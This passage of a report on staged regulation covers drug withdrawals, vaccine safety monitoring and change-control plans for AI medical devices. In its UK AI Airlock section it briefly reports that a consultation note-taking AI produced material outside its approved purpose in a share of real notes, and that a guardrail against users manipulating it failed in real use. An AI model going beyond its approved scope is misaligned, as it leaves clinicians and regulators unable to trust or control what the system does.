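| October 2022 | After a hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
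| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval, with effect the same day |

The trial took nine years partly because the drug's approval made it harder to recruit women in the United States. Once doctors there could prescribe the drug, few women wanted to risk receiving a placebo, so the company recruited most participants abroad, mainly in Russia and Ukraine. Among 1,708 women, 11.0 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on the placebo. The babies' health did not differ significantly either.

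The drug's makers argued that it might still help typical American patients, who they said were at higher risk than the women in the second trial. That was a reasonable hypothesis, since only 23 per cent of the participants were American. But the FDA's reviewers found no convincing effect in the American women or in other high-risk groups. The second trial ruled out the fall of about a third that the first had suggested, but not a smaller benefit.

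Covis Pharma, Makena's last owner, tried repeatedly to keep the drug on the market while it ran more studies (Fortune, 2023). Because approval had no end date, the FDA had to prove its case for removal while sales continued. The final decision came two and a half years after the FDA first proposed withdrawal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Makena stayed on sale for 12 years, including four after the trial had failed. Monitoring had worked in this case, but the procedure for acting on its results caused the delay.

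### What the United States changed in 2022

Before 2022 the FDA seldom went through such proceedings. According to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*, it usually tried to persuade companies privately to withdraw their products. It also had little power to make companies start confirmatory trials before approval. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official quoted by RAPS, recalled that if a drug met the criteria for accelerated approval but the confirmatory trial had not begun, "we couldn't say no".

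Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. It must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval, and these can include recruitment targets and a completion date. It can withdraw approval if the trial fails or if the company does not pursue it diligently. The company still receives notice and can meet the commissioner or a delegate and appeal in writing, and the public can comment. But the law no longer requires a formal hearing like the one held for Makena.

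Earlier approvals suggest that the power over timing could help. In Tibau and colleagues' series, drugs whose trials were already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Some of this difference arises because a trial that starts a year before approval has a year less to run afterwards. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials sooner. Still, an early start reduces the problem that slowed the Makena trial, because patients join before they can get the drug from their own doctors.

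Starting a confirmatory trial before approval does not guarantee prompt results. Makena's trial began 15 months before the drug was approved, but took more than seven years after approval to finish. For a drug like Makena, recruitment targets would matter more than an early start, provided the FDA acted when a company missed them.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that the agency "generally intends" to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. A trial would normally count as under way once it had begun recruiting and had a realistic completion date and a credible plan for meeting it. Gibson Dunn also says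 companies will have to spend more money earlier. That could discourage small companies with useful drugs, but a company that cannot afford to start a trial may not be able to finish one either. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The agency had approved it in February 2021, and within months a confirmatory trial suggested that patients on it died sooner. The company stopped selling the drug that October but later contested its removal. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, taking seven months compared with thirty for Makena. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024* judged the new procedure an improvement, mainly because it used fewer staff. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the cancer drug Tazverik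 lost both its approved uses in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem.

Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial fails, but it is still not required to. A stricter law would automatically suspend approval after a failed trial unless the FDA found a reason to continue it. This would protect patients from useless drugs, but it could also remove a good drug because of a badly designed trial, so the agency would need a quick way to make exceptions.

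Europe's annual renewals come closer to that version, since a medicine loses its authorisation unless the Commission renews it. But Europe has not always removed medicines faster than the United States. The confirmatory trial of belantamab mafodotin, another myeloma drug, failed in November 2022. Its maker began withdrawing it in the United States that month at the FDA's request, but the drug kept its European authorisation until December 2023, when the refusal to renew took effect. Withdrawal did not prevent the company from finding a use in which the drug worked, and in 2025, after new trials had succeeded, both regulators approved it again in combination with other drugs.

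### Adaptive licensing and the European pilot

Accelerated and conditional approval give every eligible patient access at once. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler, then EMA's senior medical officer, and colleagues proposed a scheme closer to staged authorisation, which they called adaptive licensing. One colleague, Kenneth Oye, had co-written the 2010 survey of planned adaptation in American regulation. The group objected to treating approval as the moment when a medicine goes from experimental to safe and effective, because uncertainty falls gradually.

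Under this proposal, a regulator would first license a medicine for a small group of patients, such as those with severe disease and no other treatment. Doctors would record the results for everyone treated while further trials continued. After each round of evidence, the regulator would widen, keep, narrow or withdraw the licence. Groups of patients are the modules in this scheme, and more patients would be exposed only as evidence accumulated.

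EMA tested the idea, under the name "adaptive pathways", in a pilot from March 2014 to August 2016. Companies submitted 62 proposals, and the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion. Six of these received joint advice from EMA and the bodies that assess whether new medicines are worth paying for. Companies got advice on planning their evidence, but the pilot created no new kind of licence, so it could not show whether regulators would narrow or withdraw a staged licence after disappointing results.

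Critics thought the pilot would lower standards. Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2016 that companies often fail to complete the studies they promise, that regulators seldom remove medicines afterwards, and that patients would bear the risk in the meantime. They also doubted that records from ordinary care could replace randomised trials. Doctors choose who receives a new drug, and if they give it to fitter patients, those patients will live longer whether or not the drug works.

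IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, made the related objection that EMA had not explained how it would use data from ordinary care to settle questions the trials had left open. Health services also worried that they would have to pay for a medicine of uncertain value and would find it hard to stop once patients depended on it.

The EMA replied that it would still weigh benefits against risks by the usual standards, that the approach was only for patients with serious unmet needs, and that data from ordinary care would supplement trials, not replace them. Supporters added that someone with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty, and that health services could tie the price to later results. They answered the charge that the approach exposed patients to unproven drugs by pointing out that conditional authorisation already does so, without starting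 with a small group.

Approving a medicine in stages depends on keeping the first group of patients small. Doctors can generally prescribe a medicine outside its licence, and companies profit if they do, so regulators would need to restrict supply, for example to certain hospitals that record every patient. Regulators already impose such controls on a few dangerous medicines, so this is practical, but doctors and patients would probably resist it for a drug that looked promising.

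Later figures for cancer medicines support the objection about unfinished and inconclusive studies. The European medicines that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied took a median of 4.5 years to be converted or withdrawn. Spain's health service agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 after a median wait of 2.4 years, so it often had to decide before the confirmatory results were available. After the pilot, EMA made the approach part of its ordinary scientific advice and its PRIME scheme, which gives early support to promising medicines.

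Payers still act as an unofficial second stage of authorisation in Europe, because few patients receive an expensive medicine until a health service covers it. Since January 2025, EU countries have jointly assessed how new cancer medicines and gene and cell therapies compare with existing treatments. Joint assessment will extend to other medicines for rare diseases in 2028. Each country still decides separately whether to pay, so one can wait for better evidence while another agrees to cover the medicine.

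### Rare diseases and gene therapies

Some rare diseases have too few patients for a confirmatory trial. According to RAPS, the FDA will not consider accelerated approval for a drug if no adequate trial of its benefit is feasible. The agency has been developing other routes for such cases since 2025.

In September 2025 the FDA introduced its Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which set out what evidence it will accept for treatments for very small groups of patients with a known genetic defect. A draft from February 2026 goes further and covers therapies made for individual patients, such as a gene editor that corrects one child's mutation. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Unveils New Framework to Speed Ultra-Rare Drug Approvals* (2026) describes it as a "plausible mechanism" pathway, which would let companies bypass certain trial requirements when a randomised trial is not feasible. The developer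 would have to show that the therapy corrects a known biological cause of the disease and that the patients treated so far have improved.

The US health department's *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases* (2026) specifies that such therapies would receive full approval. A product could therefore skip the conditional stage because its benefit is too hard to confirm. The argument for approval is still good in many of these cases. If a child will die without treatment and the defect is well understood, a marked recovery is strong evidence, and no trial could recruit enough similar children. Safety is harder to establish. If ten patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and a gene editor that changes the wrong piece of DNA might cause cancer years later. When FDA leaders outlined the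 pathway in late 2025, they said companies would have to keep collecting safety data after approval. Pooling results from therapies that use the same technology would help, as long as the therapies carry similar risks.

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows what can go wrong when regulators approve a treatment for a rare disease on the basis of a weak surrogate measure. Boys with Duchenne lack a muscle protein called dystrophin, and Elevidys makes their muscles produce a shortened version. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval for children aged four and five, predicting that the shortened protein would preserve movement. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October. In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless relied on secondary results to extend the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

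In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment, and another patient died in a trial of a related therapy. The FDA had just given the company, Sarepta, a designation that let it reuse safety and manufacturing data on its delivery virus in applications for other products. BioSpace reports that the agency revoked the designation within weeks, citing the three deaths. In November 2025 the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk. It had therefore treated patient groups as modules that could be added to or removed from the approval separately, but it had added the most vulnerable group after a failed test and removed it only after deaths.

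American policy on rare diseases remained unsettled in late 2026. HealthDay's *New FDA Proposal Aims to Help Patients With Hard-to-Treat Diseases* (2026) reported in February that the proposal for individual therapies was not final, and that FDA commissioner Marty Makary had also moved away from the traditional requirement for two major trials. By mid-year his successor, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, was backtracking on policies Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. On 14 October the FDA (2026) announced a new framework for rare disease drugs that would match the required evidence to the disease, the type of product and the number of patients. It published a white paper and held a public meeting two weeks later, but had not yet set any rules.

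## Vaccines: rare harms that trials could not show

Vaccines go through the same trial phases as other medicines, but rare harms matter more because vaccines are given to large numbers of healthy people. A cancer patient may accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious side effect. If a country with four million births a year vaccinated every infant, the same risk would produce 400 cases annually.

### RotaShield

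Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 of them a year worldwide but only about 20 in the United States, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, on 31 August 1998.

Intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another, had already been more common among vaccinated infants in the trials. It developed in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 who received a placebo. Even if the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39 per cent of the time. The company listed the condition as a possible side effect, and federal advisers asked for monitoring after licensing.

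These figures came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, as CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains. The agency later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. Even if none of the 7,000 had fallen ill, the rule of three would have allowed a risk of up to 4 in 10,000. A few cases also occur without any vaccine, so a single extra one would not stand out. If it takes three extra cases to raise suspicion, the detection power is:

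| Infants vaccinated | If the vaccine harms 1 in 10,000 | If it harms 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 35,000 | 68 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 100,000 | over 99 per cent | over 99 per cent |

The hint in the trials may have been partly due to chance, because all five cases followed a second or third dose, whereas RotaShield turned out to raise the risk mainly after the first.

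By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases to VAERS, the national system for suspected vaccine reactions. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the number reported was not alarming in itself. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher.

The CDC looked for better evidence in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in northern California. Among 9,802 vaccinated infants there were three cases. The rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but the margin of error was 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota showed a similar rate, also based on very few cases.

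None of this proved that the vaccine was responsible. The CDC still recommended suspending vaccination that July, partly because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive within several months. By October, a national study had found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher than normal 3 to 14 days after the first dose, as Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016) recount in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. That month the advisers withdrew their recommendation and the company took RotaShield off the market. The 1.5 million doses would have reached at least 500,000 infants, so the vaccine probably caused at least 50 cases.

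### Trials of 70,000 infants

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008), by Heyse, Kuter and colleagues at Merck, describes how the company redesigned the main trial. Merck planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo. It would then add groups of 10,000 until the results met a safety standard or the total reached 100,000. It needed one extra group.

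Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and compared the running total with limits fixed in advance. If the placebo group had no cases, three in the vaccine group within a week of vaccination would be enough to consider stopping the trial. In simulations, a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield reached a limit 85 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a harmless one.

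The trial found no increase in risk, and neither did a similarly large trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix. But the final standard required only that the upper confidence limit for the relative risk be no higher than 10, because so few cases were expected.

After licensing, researchers found that both vaccines can cause intussusception, at a rate of about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. A risk of 2 in 100,000 would produce an average of 0.7 extra cases among 35,000 vaccinated infants, too few to detect. RotaShield's trials had the same problem, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 also produces an average of 0.7 extra cases among 7,000 infants. Making the trial five times larger made it possible to detect a risk one-fifth as large, but the remaining risk was smaller than that.

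### How linked health records reveal a signal

A system such as VAERS depends on someone suspecting the vaccine and filing a report. In active surveillance, analysts search the health records of everyone vaccinated. The American Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the CDC with several health care organisations, receives new data on vaccinations, hospital stays and clinic visits every week.

A computer matches each vaccination to the same person's later diagnoses. Analysts count the cases of a chosen illness within a set period, such as two weeks after a dose. They compare this count with the number expected from past rates, from unvaccinated people or from the same people at other times. If a sequential test flags an excess of cases, doctors read the original records to confirm the diagnoses and look for other explanations.

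Monitoring detects larger risks sooner. Suppose 2,000 infants in the system receive a first dose each week, and 50 in every 100,000 infants normally develop intussusception in a year. With the MaxSPRT test and the threshold of 3 from the earlier example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would typically trigger an alarm after about 13 weeks and three cases. A risk of 1 in 50,000 would take about three and a half years. Confirming the diagnoses would add to these times.

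Experience with RotaTeq fits this calculation. Yen and colleagues report that analysts using the Datalink found no increase in intussusception among infants vaccinated between May 2006 and February 2010. Later American estimates of the risk were around 1 in 100,000.

Passive reports can reveal a harm faster than linked records when the illness is so unusual that even a few cases attract attention. Linked records help most with illnesses that also occur without the vaccine, provided analysts search for the right illness in the right period.

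### Withdrawing a vaccine from some people only

The decision about RotaShield was easier in the United States than it would have been elsewhere. American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving children fluids. Worldwide, the virus killed about 46 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine that prevented only half of these deaths would have saved 23 lives for every one or two bowel obstructions it caused. Obstructions are more dangerous where surgery is scarce, but even if all of them had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

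Many public health experts wanted to keep studying RotaShield in developing countries. That did not happen, partly because some governments were reluctant to test a product that had left the American market. Each country could in principle have made its own decision, but the American withdrawal influenced the others. Even the United States did not have another rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

Regulators made a narrower change in 2021 to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. By the end of March, the British regulator had received 79 reports of blood clots combined with low platelet counts, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. Statisticians at the University of Cambridge compared this risk with the benefit over 16 weeks when infection rates were low:

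| Per 100,000 people vaccinated | Serious clotting cases caused | Intensive care admissions for COVID-19 prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 29 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 0.2 | 14.1 |

In April British advisers recommended offering healthy people under 30 a different vaccine, and in May they raised the limit to 40. Germany recommended the vaccine mainly for people aged 60 and over. Because the advice differed by age group, older people kept their protection while younger people avoided the risk. The change did little harm because Britain had other vaccines and few infections at the time. With more infections, or no alternative vaccine, the balance of benefit and risk for people in their twenties would have been different.

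### Dengvaxia and the model that predicted harm

Regulators also used an age limit for Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, but the danger depended on whether a person had already had dengue, which age indicates only roughly. Dengue viruses come in four types. A first infection is usually mild, a second with another type is much more likely to be severe, and later ones are usually mild again.

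The maker, Sanofi Pasteur, tested the vaccine on about 31,000 children in Asia and Latin America. It prevented about 60 per cent of dengue cases over the first 25 months. But in July 2015, third-year results from Asia showed that vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 were hospitalised with dengue more often than unvaccinated ones. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* gives the relative risk as 7.45.

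The cause might have been the children's age, or that fewer of them had already had dengue. Researchers had taken blood before vaccination from only some participants, so they could not tell which. Regulators approved the vaccine from age 9 because the trials showed no excess risk in older children.

In September 2016, Ferguson, Rodríguez-Barraquer and colleagues proposed in *Benefits and risks of the Sanofi-Pasteur dengue vaccine* that the vaccine acts like a silent infection. A vaccinated child who has already had dengue once could then skip the dangerous second infection. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine would take the place of the mild first infection, making the child's first real infection as dangerous as a second. Temporary protection would hide this effect for an average of seven months.

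The model fitted most of the trial results, although it underestimated the sevenfold increase in the youngest group. Without the third-year data, it would still have predicted some increase in that group, which is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to known results. Ferguson and colleagues predicted that vaccination would raise the risk of hospital admission for children who had never been infected, except in the places with the most dengue. They suggested testing children's blood and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue.

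In *The Long-Term Safety, Public Health Impact, and Cost-Effectiveness of Routine Vaccination*, Flasche, Jit and colleagues (2016) compared eight models of dengue vaccination for the WHO, including Sanofi's own. All eight predicted that vaccination would increase hospital admissions where only 10 per cent of nine-year-olds had had dengue, and reduce them where at least half had. All eight also assumed that the vaccine acts like a silent infection, so their results do not independently confirm one another. The modellers warned that routine safety monitoring could not detect the increase in admissions, because it might take years to appear.

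The WHO recommended considering the vaccine only where about 70 per cent or more of the target age group had already been infected. This threshold protected the population on average, but not every child.

### The Philippine school programme

The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016, according to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, a study based on interviews with policymakers. The trials still had years of follow-up left. Nobody had measured the rate of past infection among all the children in the programme, but estimates of 80 to 85 per cent were above the WHO's threshold.

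In November 2017 Sanofi announced an analysis that supplied the missing baseline data by estimating who had been infected before the first dose. It used a new blood test, which could largely distinguish natural infection from vaccination, on samples taken after the third dose. Among children aged 2 to 16 who had never been infected, vaccination raised the rate of hospital admission by 75 per cent over five years and nearly tripled the rate of severe dengue. The government suspended the programme, by which time more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

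Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assumed that 15 per cent of these children, about 125,000, had never been infected. For children aged 9 to 16, they used a 44 per cent increase in admissions among the never-infected and an 80 per cent reduction among the others. If 1 per cent of unvaccinated, never-infected children go to hospital over five years, as in the trials, the effect is:

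| Hospital admissions over five years, per 100,000 children | Without vaccination | With vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 never infected | 150 | 216 |
| 85,000 previously infected | 1,462 | 292 |
| All | 1,612 | 508 |

For the whole programme, this means about 550 extra admissions among never-infected children and almost 10,000 fewer among previously infected children. These totals are rough, because admission rates differ between countries, most of the children had not received all three doses, and the increase in this age group was not statistically significant. But the table shows why ordinary monitoring would have missed the harm. Comparing all vaccinated children with all unvaccinated ones would have shown a 69 per cent fall in admissions.

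A short first stage would also have missed the harm to children who had never been infected with dengue. *Dengue Vaccine*, the American recommendations of 2021, estimates that these children's risk of hospital admission if vaccinated was 0.77 times that of unvaccinated children in the first two years and 2.64 times in the third, though both figures are very uncertain. A regulator who reviewed the vaccine after two years might have concluded that it protected everyone. A useful trial stage would have needed a blood sample from every child at the start and at least three years of follow-up.

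The WHO now recommends testing before vaccination, so authorisation depends on past infection instead of age. However, some test results are wrong. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of past infections and gives a false positive for 5 per cent of never-infected children. Where 85 per cent of children have had dengue, about 1 per cent of those vaccinated would be never-infected, but where only 30 per cent have had it, the share would be about 13 per cent.

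Regulators and advisers have since applied the lesson to Qdenga, Takeda's dengue vaccine. Its trials had too few cases of two dengue types to rule out a similar harm, so WHO advisers asked for models (*Report from the World Health Organization’s immunization and vaccines related implementation research* meeting in 2023). *Efficacy, public health impact and optimal use of the Takeda dengue vaccine* (2025) found a possible increase in risk for children never infected with dengue, especially those vaccinated at age 4 or 5, and informed the WHO's advice.

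### Public trust after Dengvaxia

Many Filipinos blamed the vaccine for any severe case or death from dengue in a vaccinated child. Flasche and colleagues estimated in 2019 that vaccination would account for about 28 per cent of severe cases among vaccinated children, but no test could show which cases it had caused.

Two sets of surveys found a sharp loss of confidence in vaccines. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2018 (press release, *Breaking research*). Ulep and Uy (2022), in *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines*, cite surveys in which the share who agreed fell from 97.6 to 65.9 per cent over the same period, then recovered to 88.4 per cent by late 2019. The first fall may be so much larger because many people moved from strong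 to weak agreement.

The timing makes Dengvaxia a likely cause of much of this fall, although Larson described Sanofi's announcement as "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment". It is less clear whether Dengvaxia also caused the fall in vaccination. Coverage with the basic childhood vaccines dropped sharply in 2013 and reached 65 per cent in 2014, before the Dengvaxia programme began. Ulep and Uy mainly blame poor planning and purchasing, which repeatedly left clinics without vaccines. Measles outbreaks also occurred both before and after the programme, with 58,848 cases in 2014 and 48,525 in 2019.

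They accept that the controversy made matters worse. Coverage fell again after 2017, most of all among richer families, who had also lost more confidence in vaccines. But shortages continued through those years, so the surveys cannot show how much of the decline was due to fear.

Supply problems probably explain more of the long decline in vaccination coverage than fear does, while Dengvaxia explains part of the drop after 2017. Health officials still put more weight on fear. Manila Bulletin's *DOH warns of possible disease outbreaks if vaccination rates remain low* (2025) reports that one official named hesitancy as the main reason the country reached only 61 per cent of its target for fully immunised children in 2024. Yet in surveys from early 2025 cited by The Philippine Star (2026), more than 85 per cent of Filipinos considered vaccines safe and important. If fear were the main obstacle,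 coverage should have recovered along with confidence.

The loss of trust does not mean that Sanofi should have withheld its analysis. Ferguson and colleagues had published their prediction 14 months before Sanofi's 2017 announcement, while the school programme was still running. If health officials had told parents then that the vaccine might harm children who had never had dengue, and had offered a test or a choice, the announcement would have been less shocking.

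## AI medical devices: changes approved in advance

Unlike a vaccine, whose composition stays the same after licensing, AI software changes whenever its manufacturer retrains it. The regulator's evidence is then about a version no longer in use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns hospitals not to assume that evidence for one version supports a modified one.

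Reviewing every change would keep the evidence current but delay improvements. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of EU law, finds that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices by June 2026.

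A locked model can still become less accurate, which engineers call performance drift. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see older patients, its images no longer resemble those the model was trained on, and the model makes more mistakes. Locking the software prevents bad updates but leaves drift uncorrected. Regulators are trying to deal with both problems by approving certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. Each new version is then a module of the authorisation, approved in advance provided it passes set tests.

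### The American change control plan

The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application and later make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued it on 18 August 2025. It is not binding. A plan has three parts:

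- **Description of modifications:** a list of the planned changes, including whether each will apply everywhere or differ between hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** the methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), had the same three parts. It advised manufacturers to list only a few specific, testable changes, and to compare each new version of a device with both the original and the one before it. If a new version misses a pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer must not release it. Releasing it would generally make the device illegal to sell.

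Under such a plan, the FDA approves the rules in advance, and the manufacturer decides whether each new version meets them. The manufacturer keeps the test results in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to re-examine these changes when it reviews later applications. The pass marks have to be precise because the manufacturer applies them itself and wants its update to pass.

### An invented example

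Suppose a company sells software that reads wrist X-rays in emergency departments and flags possible fractures. The approved version finds 90 per cent of them. The company's plan might include:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed change | Retrain the model on new wrist X-rays, including images from two more makes of X-ray machine |
| Performance limit | On a sealed test set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of fractures found must lie above 87 per cent. The share found in patients over 80 must not fall by more than 5 percentage points |
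| Monitoring rule | Check 200 confirmed fractures a month from all hospitals combined. Restore the previous version if the software missed 30 or more |
| Outside the plan | Detecting bone tumours, reading ankle X-rays or sending results directly to patients |

If a retrained version finds 905 of 1,000 fractures in the test set, the lower end of the interval is 88.7 per cent and the version passes. If it finds 181 of 200, the rate is the same but the lower end is 86.4 per cent, so it fails. A company with a small test set may therefore be unable to release a good update.

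The separate limit for older patients can reveal a decline in detection even when the overall rate improves. Suppose older patients have 100 of the 1,000 fractures, and the share detected falls from 90 to 75 per cent in this group but rises to 92 per cent in everyone else. The overall share would still rise slightly, to 90.3 per cent.

A pass is also less convincing when a company has tested several versions. If it tests ten inadequate versions and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 40 per cent. The FDA asks applicants how they will prevent bias when they use the same test data more than once.

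After release, the monitoring rule would cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of months. If the share of fractures found fell to 80 per cent, the rule would detect the fall within a month 97 per cent of the time. A fall to 85 per cent would trigger it about half the time in the first month and about 90 per cent of the time within three months.

Suppose the retrained model also recognises bone tumours reliably. The company still needs a new authorisation to offer this, because the FDA has not reviewed the new use or the method of testing it. The FDA gives a similar example of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. A manufacturer that retrains this software to detect collapsed lungs equally well must apply again before adding that function.

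Software also allows a first stage that exposes no patients to the new version's mistakes. In a "shadow run", the company can run the new version in the background on real X-rays while doctors see only the old version's results. This can reveal errors, but not how doctors would respond to the new results. Restoring an old version is much easier than recalling a vaccine or released mosquitoes, but it does not help patients already sent home with a missed fracture. The FDA does not require manufacturers to start with a few hospitals, so an update that passes its tests could reach every user at once.

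### How manufacturers have used the plans

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Under its plan, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of cases found) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who are correctly cleared). The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and had to show that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

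Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Public documents for 72 per cent of these plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts and how the company would notify users. For the rest, hospitals could not learn everything they needed to know about how the software might change from those documents.

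Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Uptake may be low because a plan helps only with changes a company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this criticism of a European Commission proposal to add such plans to EU device law. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

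### The UK AI Airlock

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has tested change plans in its AI Airlock. This is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and officials examine how rules would work for real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications:

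| Product | What it does | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises records when patients leave hospital | Change plans and monitoring |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | Monitoring with few patients |
| DeepX AI | Prioritises skin lesions that may be cancer | Accuracy across skin tones |
| TORTUS | Writes notes from medical consultations | When note-taking becomes medical advice |
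| Nu and Aegis | Support and monitor people losing weight | When a wellness product becomes a medical device |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How to measure accuracy |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Validation and updates |

NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation covered changes to the model's instructions, its reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. The team tracked how often summaries contained invented content, whether they were complete and whether the source records supported them. A change could go ahead only if the new version met every threshold on these same measures. Devos and colleagues recommended a similar link between prediction and monitoring for gene drives.

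Eye2Gene and DeepX AI took part only in simulations, so the Airlock provides more evidence about how to write a plan than about whether one would stop a harmful update. In the simulations, participants discussed whether DeepX AI's plan could allow clinicians to confirm fewer of the device's results, in stages. This could greatly increase the risk even though the model would stay the same. The simulations also showed that a reliable trigger is hard to set for Eye2Gene, because there are few patients and genetic tests are often inconclusive.

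TORTUS provided the best evidence on the gap between controlled tests and real use. Its developers tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real conditions. The first removed invented content and worked in both settings. The second was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into doing things outside its purpose. It worked in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users were not trying to do this.

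The MHRA also reports signs of material outside the product's purpose in about 39 per cent of real notes without active guardrails and 20 per cent with them. This difference is hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant effect, unless the comparison included other safeguards. Either way, software can go beyond its approved purpose without any update.

Doctors' checking can also become less effective over time. In real use, TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989, so about 1 per cent of the output assessed was wrong. Workshop participants thought that users might check such a reliable product less carefully and so miss more of its errors. They discussed tracking how long users spend reviewing the output and how much they edit it.

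British law did not formally provide for change plans during these tests. Draft regulations from 2026 would introduce them, but only for devices that an independent body must assess. The plans would not cover the lowest-risk devices or general laboratory tests.

### Recalls, incident reports and drift

Recalls give some idea of how often devices fail after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of these devices were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, though that share may fall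 as researchers follow the newer devices for longer.

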